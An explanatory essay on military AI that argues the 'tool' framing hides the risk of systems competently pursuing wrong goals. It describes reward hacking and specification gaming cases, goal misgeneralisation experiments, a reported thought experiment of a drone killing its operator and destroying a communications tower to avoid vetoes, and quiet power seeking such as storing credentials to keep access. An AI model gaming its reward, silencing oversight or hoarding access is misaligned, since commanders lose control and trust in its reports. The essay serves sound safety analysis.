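# How calling military AI a tool can hide the risk that it pursues the wrong goals

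## What does it mean to call military AI a tool?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, recognise targets in imagery, draft plans and steer unmanned vehicles. Engineers build much of this software with machine learning. They run a training process that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the program does well on examples or in simulation, instead of writing its rules by hand. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that US forces used AI against Iran to send more than 2,000 munitions at some 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours.

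Officials mostly call military AI systems tools. The Pentagon's own news service used the headline *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* for its report on a system just introduced to staff (Lopez, 2025). Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who wants "functional battlefield tools" to help troops find targets and strike them faster. Officials at US Special Operations Command also spoke of a tool, but one for freeing up troops' time. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, noticed the same habit in a Pentagon poster that urges staff to "use" AI, as they would a tool. Nichols would rather treat AI agents as subordinates, which is one of several alternatives to calling them tools.

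The *tool framing* describes an AI system as an instrument that gets its purpose from its user and can only work or fail. The *agent framing* describes it as something that selects actions to reach goals, without claiming that it is conscious or morally responsible. Suppose an officer is using drones to carry out a search. An officer who thinks of the drones as tools might ask how likely they are to lose their radio link, while one who thinks of them as agents might ask what they will do to complete the search after losing it.

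### From a rifle to a system that takes orders in words

The word "tool" fits a rifle completely. The soldier decides what to shoot at and why. The rifle provides range and accuracy, though it may jam. If the wrong person dies, an investigator only has to check what the soldier did and whether the rifle malfunctioned.

An autopilot is a slightly less obvious example of a tool, because it works for hours without anyone touching the controls and corrects for every gust. But the pilot chose the heading and altitude, and engineers wrote the rules that turn a deviation into a movement of the rudder. Someone with the documentation can trace that movement back to the deviation. When a conventional autopilot flies an aircraft into a hill, the explanation will be a wrong setting, a bad sensor or a mistake in the code.

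The rules in a target-recognition program are hard to find. Engineers train a neural network (a program made of those adjustable numerical settings) on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting the settings until its labels match theirs. Nobody writes down what separates a missile launcher from a fuel truck, and the distinction can't easily be read off the settings afterwards. But the program only labels each picture, and an analyst then decides what to do about the label. Testers can also count the launchers it missed and the trucks it wrongly flagged. Thinking of it as a tool with an error rate therefore leaves out fairly little.

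An *agentic system* receives a task, then plans and carries out many steps with little human direction. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* illustrates the shift from generative tools to agentic systems with the example of a holiday. A generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy, while an agentic system also books the flights and hotel and adjusts the itinerary. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), from a Defense Department information centre, describes a similar military shift from isolated AI tools towards integrated systems that analyse data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention.

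The clearest official example is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Almost every military drone now needs at least one trained operator to control it remotely in all but the simplest tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written intent into action by a whole fleet (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs a partner organisation in the project, asked for orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without menus or the need to program behaviours. The Pentagon announced progress on 19 November 2026 but will publish results only when the challenge ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

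A vendor's demonstration gives some idea of what happens after a human gives the order. NextGen Defense described company footage of Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator on a search-and-destroy mission. The software confirmed the human's order and sent ground vehicles to hidden positions. Drones took off from the vehicles, shared sensor data and located the target. One drone then attacked while another kept watch and produced a report. Promotional footage is poor evidence of how well a product works, but it does show what the product is meant to do.

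In a mission like that, the order sets the goal and perhaps some limits. It doesn't specify which vehicle moves first, what counts as a good hiding place, whether a doubtful sighting deserves a second look, or when to stop searching. Unlike the rifle, a trained system has to make these choices itself, and how it makes them depends largely on its training, in which the commander who gave the order had no part.

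Officials still call AI agents tools. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* presented a network of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The announcement calls them "AI-enabled tools" and promises that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. A defence intelligence official who does not work on the programme, speaking about agents in general, told Defense One that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). Other official language is less modest. In November the office that leads Agent Network was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, as Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence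 Office* (2026) reported.

A good reason to call military AI a tool is that the word keeps people responsible for how it is used. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. A commander who describes the weapon as only a tool cannot then shift the blame onto it.

### The vocabulary of wrong objectives

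An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. A brigade has to cross a valley at dawn. During the night, its commander orders an agentic system with six reconnaissance drones to find the enemy's mobile missile launchers.

The *intended objective* is what the commander or designer wants achieved. In this example, it is for the brigade to get across without a launcher firing on it. Communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle, according to one of the Army researchers building COA-GPT, an experimental planning system (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

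The developers could not train the drone system on thousands of real crossings, so they simulated flights and scored them by the number of launchers that human reviewers confirmed in the drones' pictures. This score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that matches the intended objective only under some conditions. It matches well if reviewers are careful and each launcher counts only once.

The system's *learned objective* is the result its behaviour actually tends to bring about across different situations. The term describes a pattern and implies no wish or feeling. To find it, a tester changes the situation (moves the launchers, blocks a flight path, swaps the reviewers) and watches which result the drones keep producing.

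*Misalignment* means that a system pursues an objective other than the intended one. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the word in this sense and distinguishes it from unreliability, partly because greater capability has opposite effects on the two. A drone system that finds launchers unreliably gets more useful as it improves, but one that has learned to look for the wrong thing may only get better at finding it.

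*Goal divergence* occurs when a misaligned system's actions serve the objective it learned at the expense of the intended one. The valley drones could be misaligned throughout a year of exercises without any goal divergence, because the same flights serve both objectives on the exercise ground.

A system can become misaligned through *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, in which it scores well on the stated reward without doing what the designers meant to encourage. The drones might photograph one launcher from four sides so that the reviewers count four launchers. CNAS describes a laboratory case in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, and people judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

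In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system can learn the wrong goal even if the score used in training is faultless. The learned goal matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. Suppose every simulated launcher stood beside a road. Searching the roads would earn the same points as searching for launchers, and drones that had learned to search roads would competently keep doing so when the enemy parked in the woods. The standard example, which CNAS also describes, is a game in which a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end.

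*Reliability engineering* is the practice of measuring and reducing how often a system fails to perform its specified function. Armed forces have strong reasons to be good at it. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. According to CNAS, such disasters led to decades of investment in testing, which has been reasonably effective for conventional software, where engineers can trace the logic. For the valley drones, reliability engineers would count engine failures, dropped links and misread images, and they would rate the six drones highly if they searched the roads all night without a fault.

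A *long horizon* task has many dependent steps and runs for hours or days before anyone checks the result, as the search does from dusk to dawn. AI models have only recently become able to do such tasks. Nichols cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2023 the models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four minutes. By August 2026 that task length had passed 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably. These figures measure the human's working time, not the model's, and few commanders would accept a subordinate who succeeds half the time. But the growth explains why armed forces are now willing to hand over whole missions instead of single steps.

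### Autonomy, learning and goal pursuit

Most public debate about military AI is about *autonomy*, or acting without a human. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons on that basis. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, which a human watches and can stop, falls between the two. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that these definitions are based mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

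A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) classes as autonomous the close-in guns that most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, as well as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds the Israeli Harpy drone, which could already find and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), notes that armed forces generally use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision.

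A weapon's autonomy also depends partly on what its users allow it to do. The drone maker Anduril markets its Altius as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. Just Security reports that, in practice, an operator has had to approve each engagement. An order from headquarters could remove that requirement overnight without changing anything the software had learned.

Here, *learning* means that training produced the behaviour. A target-recognition program has learned a great deal but may have no autonomy.

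*Goal pursuit* is the ability to find new routes to the same end, and a tester can check for it by blocking the usual route. An old-fashioned convoy planner passes this test because, when told that a bridge is down, it finds another way to the depot. It does this without any machine learning, since a programmer wrote both the map search and the objective, "least travel time". That objective may be a bad one (there may be an ambush on the quickest road), but anyone can read it in the code, which isn't possible with a learned objective. Goal pursuit also comes in degrees. A homing missile that turns when its target turns has very little of it, because the missile can vary only its steering.

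| System | Acts without a human | Training produced its behaviour | Finds new routes to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | No | No | No |
| Conventional autopilot | Yes, in holding a set course | No | Only by correcting its steering |
| Naval close-in gun | Yes, once the crew switches it on | No | Only by correcting its aim |
| Target-recognition program | No, an analyst acts on the label | Yes | No |
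| Hand-written convoy planner | No, the convoy commander decides | No | Yes, among the roads on its map |
| Agentic drone system with a language model | Yes, for many steps | Yes | Yes, across many kinds of action |

The risk that a system competently pursues a wrong objective that people can't read belongs to the last row of the table, where all three properties are present. People lose sight of this when they use "autonomous" or "agentic" for every row. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compared how technology and consulting firms define agentic AI. It found seven features across the definitions, including autonomy, learning, memory and planning, but autonomy was the only one that every firm required. The firms still disagreed about what qualifies. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey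 appears to include them. A buyer who asks for an "agentic" product could therefore get a system from any of several rows.

A single system seldom belongs wholly to one category. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a system may have autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. Anyone who calls an AI system autonomous should therefore specify which functions are autonomous, how far that autonomy extends, and how its limits work in operational practice. The valley drones, for example, choose their own search pattern but cannot fire.

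*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how the human's role changes as autonomy grows. At first the software is an analytic tool, and the operator visibly makes the decisions. Later it ranks, filters and frames the information before the operator sees any of it. The operator becomes more of a supervisor, whose decisions depend in part on what the system presents. The promise that Agent Network does not select or strike targets is reassuring about firing, but it covers only one function. The agents still filter which options reach the commander, so a wrong learned objective could do damage at that stage even if a human approves every strike. A similar concern applies to the agents that the Army is training for cyber work under human supervision, which TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* described in August 2026.

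### The argument in premises

The argument against calling military AI a tool is that doing so can lead armed forces to overlook systems that pursue the wrong goal effectively. This argument has four premises, each of which could be false.

1. **A tool's purpose comes from its user.** The rifle is the model. Familiar tools that serve somebody else's purpose in the user's hands would count against this, and there are some: a lorry with a speed limiter obeys the fleet owner as well as the driver. If soldiers and engineers already manage plenty of such equipment and go on calling it tools, the word does not carry the assumption that the argument attributes to it.

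2. **Trained systems acquire objectives through training.** It is not enough here that training shapes behaviour, which nobody disputes. The behaviour must also keep a steady direction when circumstances change. Had the program in the coin game blundered about once the coin moved, that would have been an ordinary breakdown. Evidence that trained systems in unfamiliar conditions nearly always fail in this scattered way, and hardly ever head competently for one wrong result, would refute the premise.

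3. **Those objectives can differ from the user's.** As a bare possibility, the robotic arm and the coin game settle the matter. A defence ministry needs to know something stronger, namely whether the difference appears in systems good enough to field and survives the developers' attempts to remove it. A training method that dependably produced the intended objective would defeat the stronger claim. A long record of agentic systems in realistic use, examined closely and free of such cases, would weaken it badly.

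4. **People who expect only breakdowns will test only for breakdowns.** This is a claim about organisations, so their documents and test plans bear on it. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as FAS quoted it, lists causes of failure such as human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack, though the list is expressly open-ended. The premise fails if testers with that outlook turn out to probe for wrong objectives anyway. It also loses its importance if ordinary reliability tests catch wrong objectives without anyone looking for them.

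The argument also assumes that people who call a system a tool expect only breakdowns from it, which its proponents can easily leave unstated. Some people clearly expect other failures too. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, explained why the department should not depend on a single model from the AI company Anthropic. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports his worry about a rogue developer who might "poison the model", and about models that "hallucinate purposefully or do not follow instructions". The rogue developer is a saboteur, and CNAS distinguishes sabotage from misalignment, which can arise in training without an adversary. But a model that disregards its instructions is a different kind of failure from a breakdown such as a rifle jamming.

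## How can training give a system an objective nobody intended?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a *reward*, and gradually comes to favour the kinds of action that earn high rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

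The *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action. A drone's policy might take in its position, its speed and the camera picture, and output a movement of the controls. Usually the policy is a neural network whose settings start out random, so its first attempts are very poor. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the settings to make actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. Because the algorithm uses the total over the whole attempt, the policy can learn to accept a lower reward now for a larger one later. After enough rounds, often millions of steps in a simulator, the policy earns about the highest total the algorithm could find.

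The engineers choose the reward, and the algorithm uses it to find a policy. The engineers' other intentions affect that policy only through changes to the reward or the simulated world.

### The score and the purpose behind it

Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward that the engineers programmed for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The *proxy return* of a policy $\pi$ is the sum of those rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps, averaged over many attempts because luck plays a part:

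$$\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Now let $r^*$ be the reward the engineers would have programmed if they could have scored every action by what they really wanted. The *intended value* of the same policy is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Training looks for the policy with the largest $\hat J$. It never calculates $J$, since nobody has written $r^*$ down. The loss is the gap between the two:

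$$L(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

Suppose a navy trains a drone to patrol a strait, and the commander wants it to find unknown ships. Rewarding that directly would require someone to check afterwards which ships really were unknown, so the engineers reward tracking, which is easier to measure. The drone earns 10 points for every hour it keeps a ship located and follows its movement. On a ten-hour flight, a drone that searches spends four hours over empty water and six hours tracking ships, so it earns 60 points and finds two unknown ships. A drone that follows one well-known ferry for the whole flight earns 100 points and finds no unknown ships.

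To calculate the loss, suppose the commander would value each unknown ship at 30 points.

| Ten-hour flight | Points earned | Unknown ships found | Worth to the commander | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 60 | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| Shadowing the ferry | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Early in training, the drone shadows the ferry on some flights and looks for unknown ships on others. If it shadows the ferry on a share $p$ of its flights, then on average it earns $60+40p$ points, finds $2-2p$ unknown ships and has a loss of $100p$ per flight. Every adjustment that raises $p$ also raises the score, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. The engineers see the score climb from 60 to 100 while the number of unknown ships found falls from two a flight to none. The radar and the engine still work, and the algorithm has found the policy with the better score.

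*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same gap but warns that its value depends on the units. If the commander had valued each ship at 60 points, the loss from searching would have been −60, although the drone would have flown exactly the same route. The paper therefore recommends reporting the two totals separately. It treats a rising score combined with falling performance on the real task as one sign of trouble, but not the only one, because a program may exploit a faulty reward from the start, or raise its score while the real work does not get worse.

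In 2022, Skalse and colleagues studied how common such rewards are. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward, as the patrol drone's reward does. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites their proof that a proxy can avoid this only if one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference between policies. A proxy that merely rescales the true reward is also safe. But the proof covers all possible policies, including ones that no training run would find, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't establish whether the policy that training produces will be good or bad. In a strait without a regular ferry, the same reward of 10 points an hour might have produced a decent search drone.

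The harm a flawed reward does depends largely on which situations the policy visits. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment as the average error in the reward over those situations. An overgenerous reward for shadowing ferries does no harm while the drone rarely meets one. But training moves the policy towards situations where the reward is too generous, because they raise its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern in language models, in which higher scores go with better work early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, where the score is a poor guide to quality.

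Engineers often can't reward only the result they want, because the program would never earn anything. In the computer game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Dharna and colleagues explain that a beginner succeeds so rarely that rewarding only success gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. A navy that awarded points only for discovering a submarine would have the same problem as rewarding only success in NetHack, because an untrained program would rarely find one. Other aims, such as politeness, are hard to reward because they are difficult to define in a formula, even though people recognise them easily.

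### Scoring well without doing the job

The robotic arm that only appeared to grasp an object comes from a 2017 experiment by researchers who wanted to avoid writing a reward by hand. The arm began by moving at random, and from time to time a person watched two short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The system inferred a reward from these choices. Holding the claw in front of the object passed for grasping it because people saw the scene from a single camera and had trouble judging depth. Dharna and colleagues report that the team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

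The arm is a small, old laboratory case, but it shows that having a person assign the score still leaves a proxy for the intended goal. In this experiment, the proxy was success as seen from one camera. An intelligence officer who rates an AI system's reports by how thorough they look would create a similar proxy.

The best-known case involves a boat-racing game from 2016. The researchers used the game's points as the reward, expecting them to reflect progress in the race. Instead, their program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players on average. The researchers could not have found this by examining the reward alone, because the problem also depended on the targets reappearing and the lagoon being wide enough to turn in.

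One case closer to military training comes from a research version of StarCraft II, a war game. Researchers had separate programs control the units on one side of a small battle and rewarded them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units can regrow their shields. The programs learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and then shoot them again, since a dead enemy yields no more reward. Damage to the enemy seems sensible to reward in combat, and it is much easier to measure than progress towards winning.

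In other StarCraft experiments, the researchers left out such intermediate rewards. The scores rose, and everyone thought training was going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the programs had learned to run their units out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in software then took over the units and fought fairly competently. Even without intermediate rewards, the programs could still exploit the simulator, so the researchers had to change how it handled its boundary.

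Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often training goes wrong. In many of them, the researchers noticed the fault by watching the program and then fixed it. Still, Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers have come to expect loopholes in a reward, and they recommend distrusting a new reward even after extensive testing.

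### A correct score and the wrong lesson

Suppose the navy's engineers notice the ferry and correct the reward. The patrol drone now earns 50 points for each unknown ship it finds and nothing for following a ship already on the navy's list. Human reviewers check every case. In the simulator, the score measures exactly what the commander wants.

In the engineers' simulator, every known ship broadcasts its identity with a radio transponder, and every unknown ship has its transponder switched off. A drone that looks for unknown ships therefore flies the same routes and earns the same points as a drone that follows silent ships. Checking for a radio signal is easier than comparing each ship with a list, so training may well produce the drone that follows silent ships.

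Then war breaks out, and forty local fishing boats, all on the navy's list, switch off their transponders so that the enemy can't find them. Meanwhile, two enemy vessels broadcast the identities of ordinary merchant ships. The drone flies well, but it finds one silent fishing boat after another and ignores the two enemy vessels, which the commander most needs to know about.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental demonstrations of this mechanism in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used the game CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earns points (10), so the reward matches the intended goal. The researchers trained programs on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin against the right-hand wall. When they later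 moved the coin, the character ran past it, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

The program might have learned to "go to the wall" rather than "go right", so the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. The character reached the wall in 114 runs and continued to the right in all of them. Yet a second part of the same system, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The two parts had learned different things, and neither was "get the coin". This suggests that it may be hard to predict a learned objective from the training set-up.

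In another experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this would be goal misgeneralisation only if the designer had wanted the program to seek lines rather than yellow things.

The remedy is more varied training, and even a little variation can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the character went for it much more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. Langosco's group needed more variation in a maze experiment. Their program, trained to find cheese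 in the upper right corner, kept heading for the corner until they had varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. The navy's engineers could add some silent fishing boats to the simulator, but only if they anticipated the need for them.

These experiments used simple games, and the researchers deliberately built in the confusion. The experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how often it occurs in equipment that an armed force would buy. Langosco and colleagues say the mechanism needs two conditions, both of which they consider common in real-world problems. Training must be varied enough to give the program real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. Whether the program then learns the proxy or the intended objective depends on which is easier to learn.

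In specification gaming the program scores highly on the reward, as the drone did with the ferry, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it scores badly in the new conditions, because the reward was right and the program is pursuing something else. Anyone checking the points would therefore notice a problem with the drone that follows fishing boats, but would think the drone that follows the ferry was succeeding. At sea nobody awards points, because they would need to know already which ships were unknown.

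A bad score in new conditions can also mean that the program has simply become incompetent. To separate the cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the program takes. On one, the program is seeking some reward. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. They speak of goal misgeneralisation when the score is low but

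$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

which means that seeking a reward makes the path more probable than a fixed rule does. In a small grid world they generated paths of known types to check the method. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, as high as paths to the correct goal. Paths that mostly wandered had 0.07. The calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that the definition never specifies how low a "low" reward has to be. But it turns the difference between a breakdown and a competently pursued wrong goal into something that researchers can, at least in a small world, measure.

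### Air combat, drones and a story that never happened

The AlphaDogfight Trials are the best-documented military example of reward design. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology, had eight teams build programs to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, in a contest that ended in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the point of view of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the simulator.

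The simulator counted damage only while the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At distance $d$ in feet, the damage per second was

$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

so it fell from 1 at the near edge to 0 at the far edge. A beginner hardly ever gets an opponent into the cone and so earns nothing. One solution is *reward shaping*, in which engineers add smaller rewards for things that an expert considers good flying. DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. For their own most advanced programs they used self-play, with earlier versions as opponents, and a sequence of tasks that began easy and approached the real fight. They add that a well-designed sequence can make shaping unnecessary.

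Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, used reward shaping. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reward. The team trained three policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three earned reward for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it. The other two, the "shooters", earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any angle, so they learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Fighter pilots helped design the first policy's reward, and the team repeatedly revised the rewards after experts watched recordings of the flights.

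To correct the aircraft's behavior, the engineers subtracted up to 4 points for flying low, starting a little above the 1,000 feet at which the rules declared an aircraft lost. They later penalized the pursuing policy for getting too close. They also penalized the fourth policy, which switched between the other three, for flying low, because switching could still take the aircraft too low even though each of the three had already learned to stay high.

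The winner, a small company called Heron Systems, relied on aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. This was success by the contest's own measure, and it would be wrong to call it specification gaming. But the damage formula depends only on aim and distance, and an air force that wants its aircraft and pilots back has other concerns in a head-on pass. DeMay and colleagues also acknowledge that the program had perfect information about the opponent's position, which no pilot has. Neither team reports an F-16 that collected reward without doing its task, but their papers describe engineers who expected a reward to produce unwanted flying and spent much of their effort preventing it. The work has since moved from simulators to real aircraft. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force flew in an F-16 under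 AI control, according to DeMay's laboratory, Johns Hopkins APL.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users on the ground and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. This is an illustration rather than a report of a particular experiment, but the book calls reward hacking a daily practical problem and advises engineers to record performance on the real task separately from the reward.

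The most famous military example is a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. Its human operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* (The War Zone, 2023) reported that Hamilton later admitted he had misspoken. The scenario came from outside the military, and the Air Force had not run the simulation.

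Hamilton's drone story is not evidence, because nobody ran the experiment, although he maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run it to see that. The story illustrates specification gaming correctly in one respect. If a drone earns points for destroying missile sites and none for obeying, a veto deprives it of points. But a program can learn by trial and error to attack its operator or the tower only if the simulator contains both as possible targets, the program hits them during training, and it earns more points afterwards. The War Zone also asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking their own side when they could have blocked such attacks altogether. If engineers require a positive order for each shot, instead of letting the drone fire unless someone objects, the drone no longer gains an advantage by silencing the operator.

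### What long missions add

A program that acts for hours before it receives any reward has trouble learning which of its actions helped. Pokémon Red, a role-playing game that Dharna and colleagues discuss, can require tens of thousands of actions before the player earns a badge. One developer therefore rewarded a program for every new screen it saw, to encourage it to explore. It left the first room quickly but then stopped in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing new screens. The developer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. Long tasks generally need such intermediate rewards, and each one is another proxy that can reward the wrong behavior.

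Long tasks also make some subgoals valuable whatever the final goal is. Suppose, as another invented example, that an agentic system needs access to a military network at each of 50 steps and has a 2% chance of losing it at every step. Its chance of completing all 50 is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Reducing the risk to 0.2% per step raises that to $0.998^{50}$, or about 90%. On a task with a single step, the same improvement would raise its chances only from 98% to 99.8%. Training on long tasks therefore rewards whatever keeps access open far more than training on short ones does, whether the task is to find ships or to order spare parts. The same argument applies to fuel, computing power, and remaining switched on, even if the system has no fear of being switched off.

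Most subgoals are harmless, or even what the designer wants. A patrol drone, for example, should keep enough fuel to get home. A subgoal becomes a problem when the system keeps pursuing it after it stops being useful, or pursues it by means that nobody authorised. In a further experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program collected keys in a maze and earned reward only for opening chests with them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. A logistics system trained during a shortage might similarly keep hoarding fuel once supplies recovered.

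CNAS describes a more worrying form, which it calls quiet power seeking. A model might store login credentials or set up lasting access to other computers to preserve its ability to act later, rather than to do immediate damage. Project Ploughshares also lists power-seeking among the risks of military agents that can plan and remember, but notes that AI safety researchers still debate it. The calculation above supports only the claim that training on long tasks creates pressure towards keeping access and resources, and the strength of that pressure depends on the reward and on what the simulator allows. The textbook's drone, for example, ran its battery down. A reward that covers a single flight and doesn't penalize an empty battery gives a program no reason to save power for the next flight.

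### Why war pulls proxies and intentions apart

A proxy works as long as conditions resemble those in which the engineers chose it, which is hard to ensure in war. Developers can't collect training data from a war that hasn't started, so they depend on exercises, simulators and records of earlier conflicts. These contain patterns that nobody thought to write down, such as fishing boats leaving their transponders on.

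*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change of surroundings can make a weapon perform worse. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even a system trained on data from many climates can do badly in the tropics if its developers kept adjusting it to do well in European trials. Reliability engineers would recognise these as mostly cases of lost competence. Unfamiliar conditions don't always expose a wrong goal, because a drone whose camera fails to recognise boats will not follow fishing boats competently. A wrong goal becomes dangerous when skills carry over to the new conditions better than the objective does, and developers work hard to make skills carry over.

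An enemy makes matters worse because it can deliberately change its behavior to exploit the drone. Once the other side notices that ships with their transponders off attract the patrol drone, it can send out cheap boats with theirs off and give its warships false identities. Situations in which the proxy fails may be rare in peacetime, but in war the enemy has a motive to create them as often as possible. The navy can retrain its drone to account for these tricks, and probably will, but the retraining will only cover deceptions the enemy has already used.

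The intended objective can also change faster than developers can retrain the system. During a crisis, a government may want its navy to find unknown ships without frightening anyone, and a week later it may want them found whatever the consequences. Commanders usually recognize such a change from the political situation. CNAS gives a related example of systems trained for tactical success without regard to escalation or strategic stability. If an exercise ends with the battle, a system gets full credit even for a victory that would provoke a wider war.

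### What changes with language-model agents

The programs in these experiments mostly learned a single task from scratch, whereas a language-model agent starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. According to CNAS, most of a model's capability used to come from this stage, followed by lighter training that mainly improved its conversational style. Since late 2024, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning on substantial tasks, such as solving mathematical problems or writing software. The ability to finish tasks used to be a by-product of training. Now that training rewards finishing directly, it also rewards any loophole that looks like finishing.

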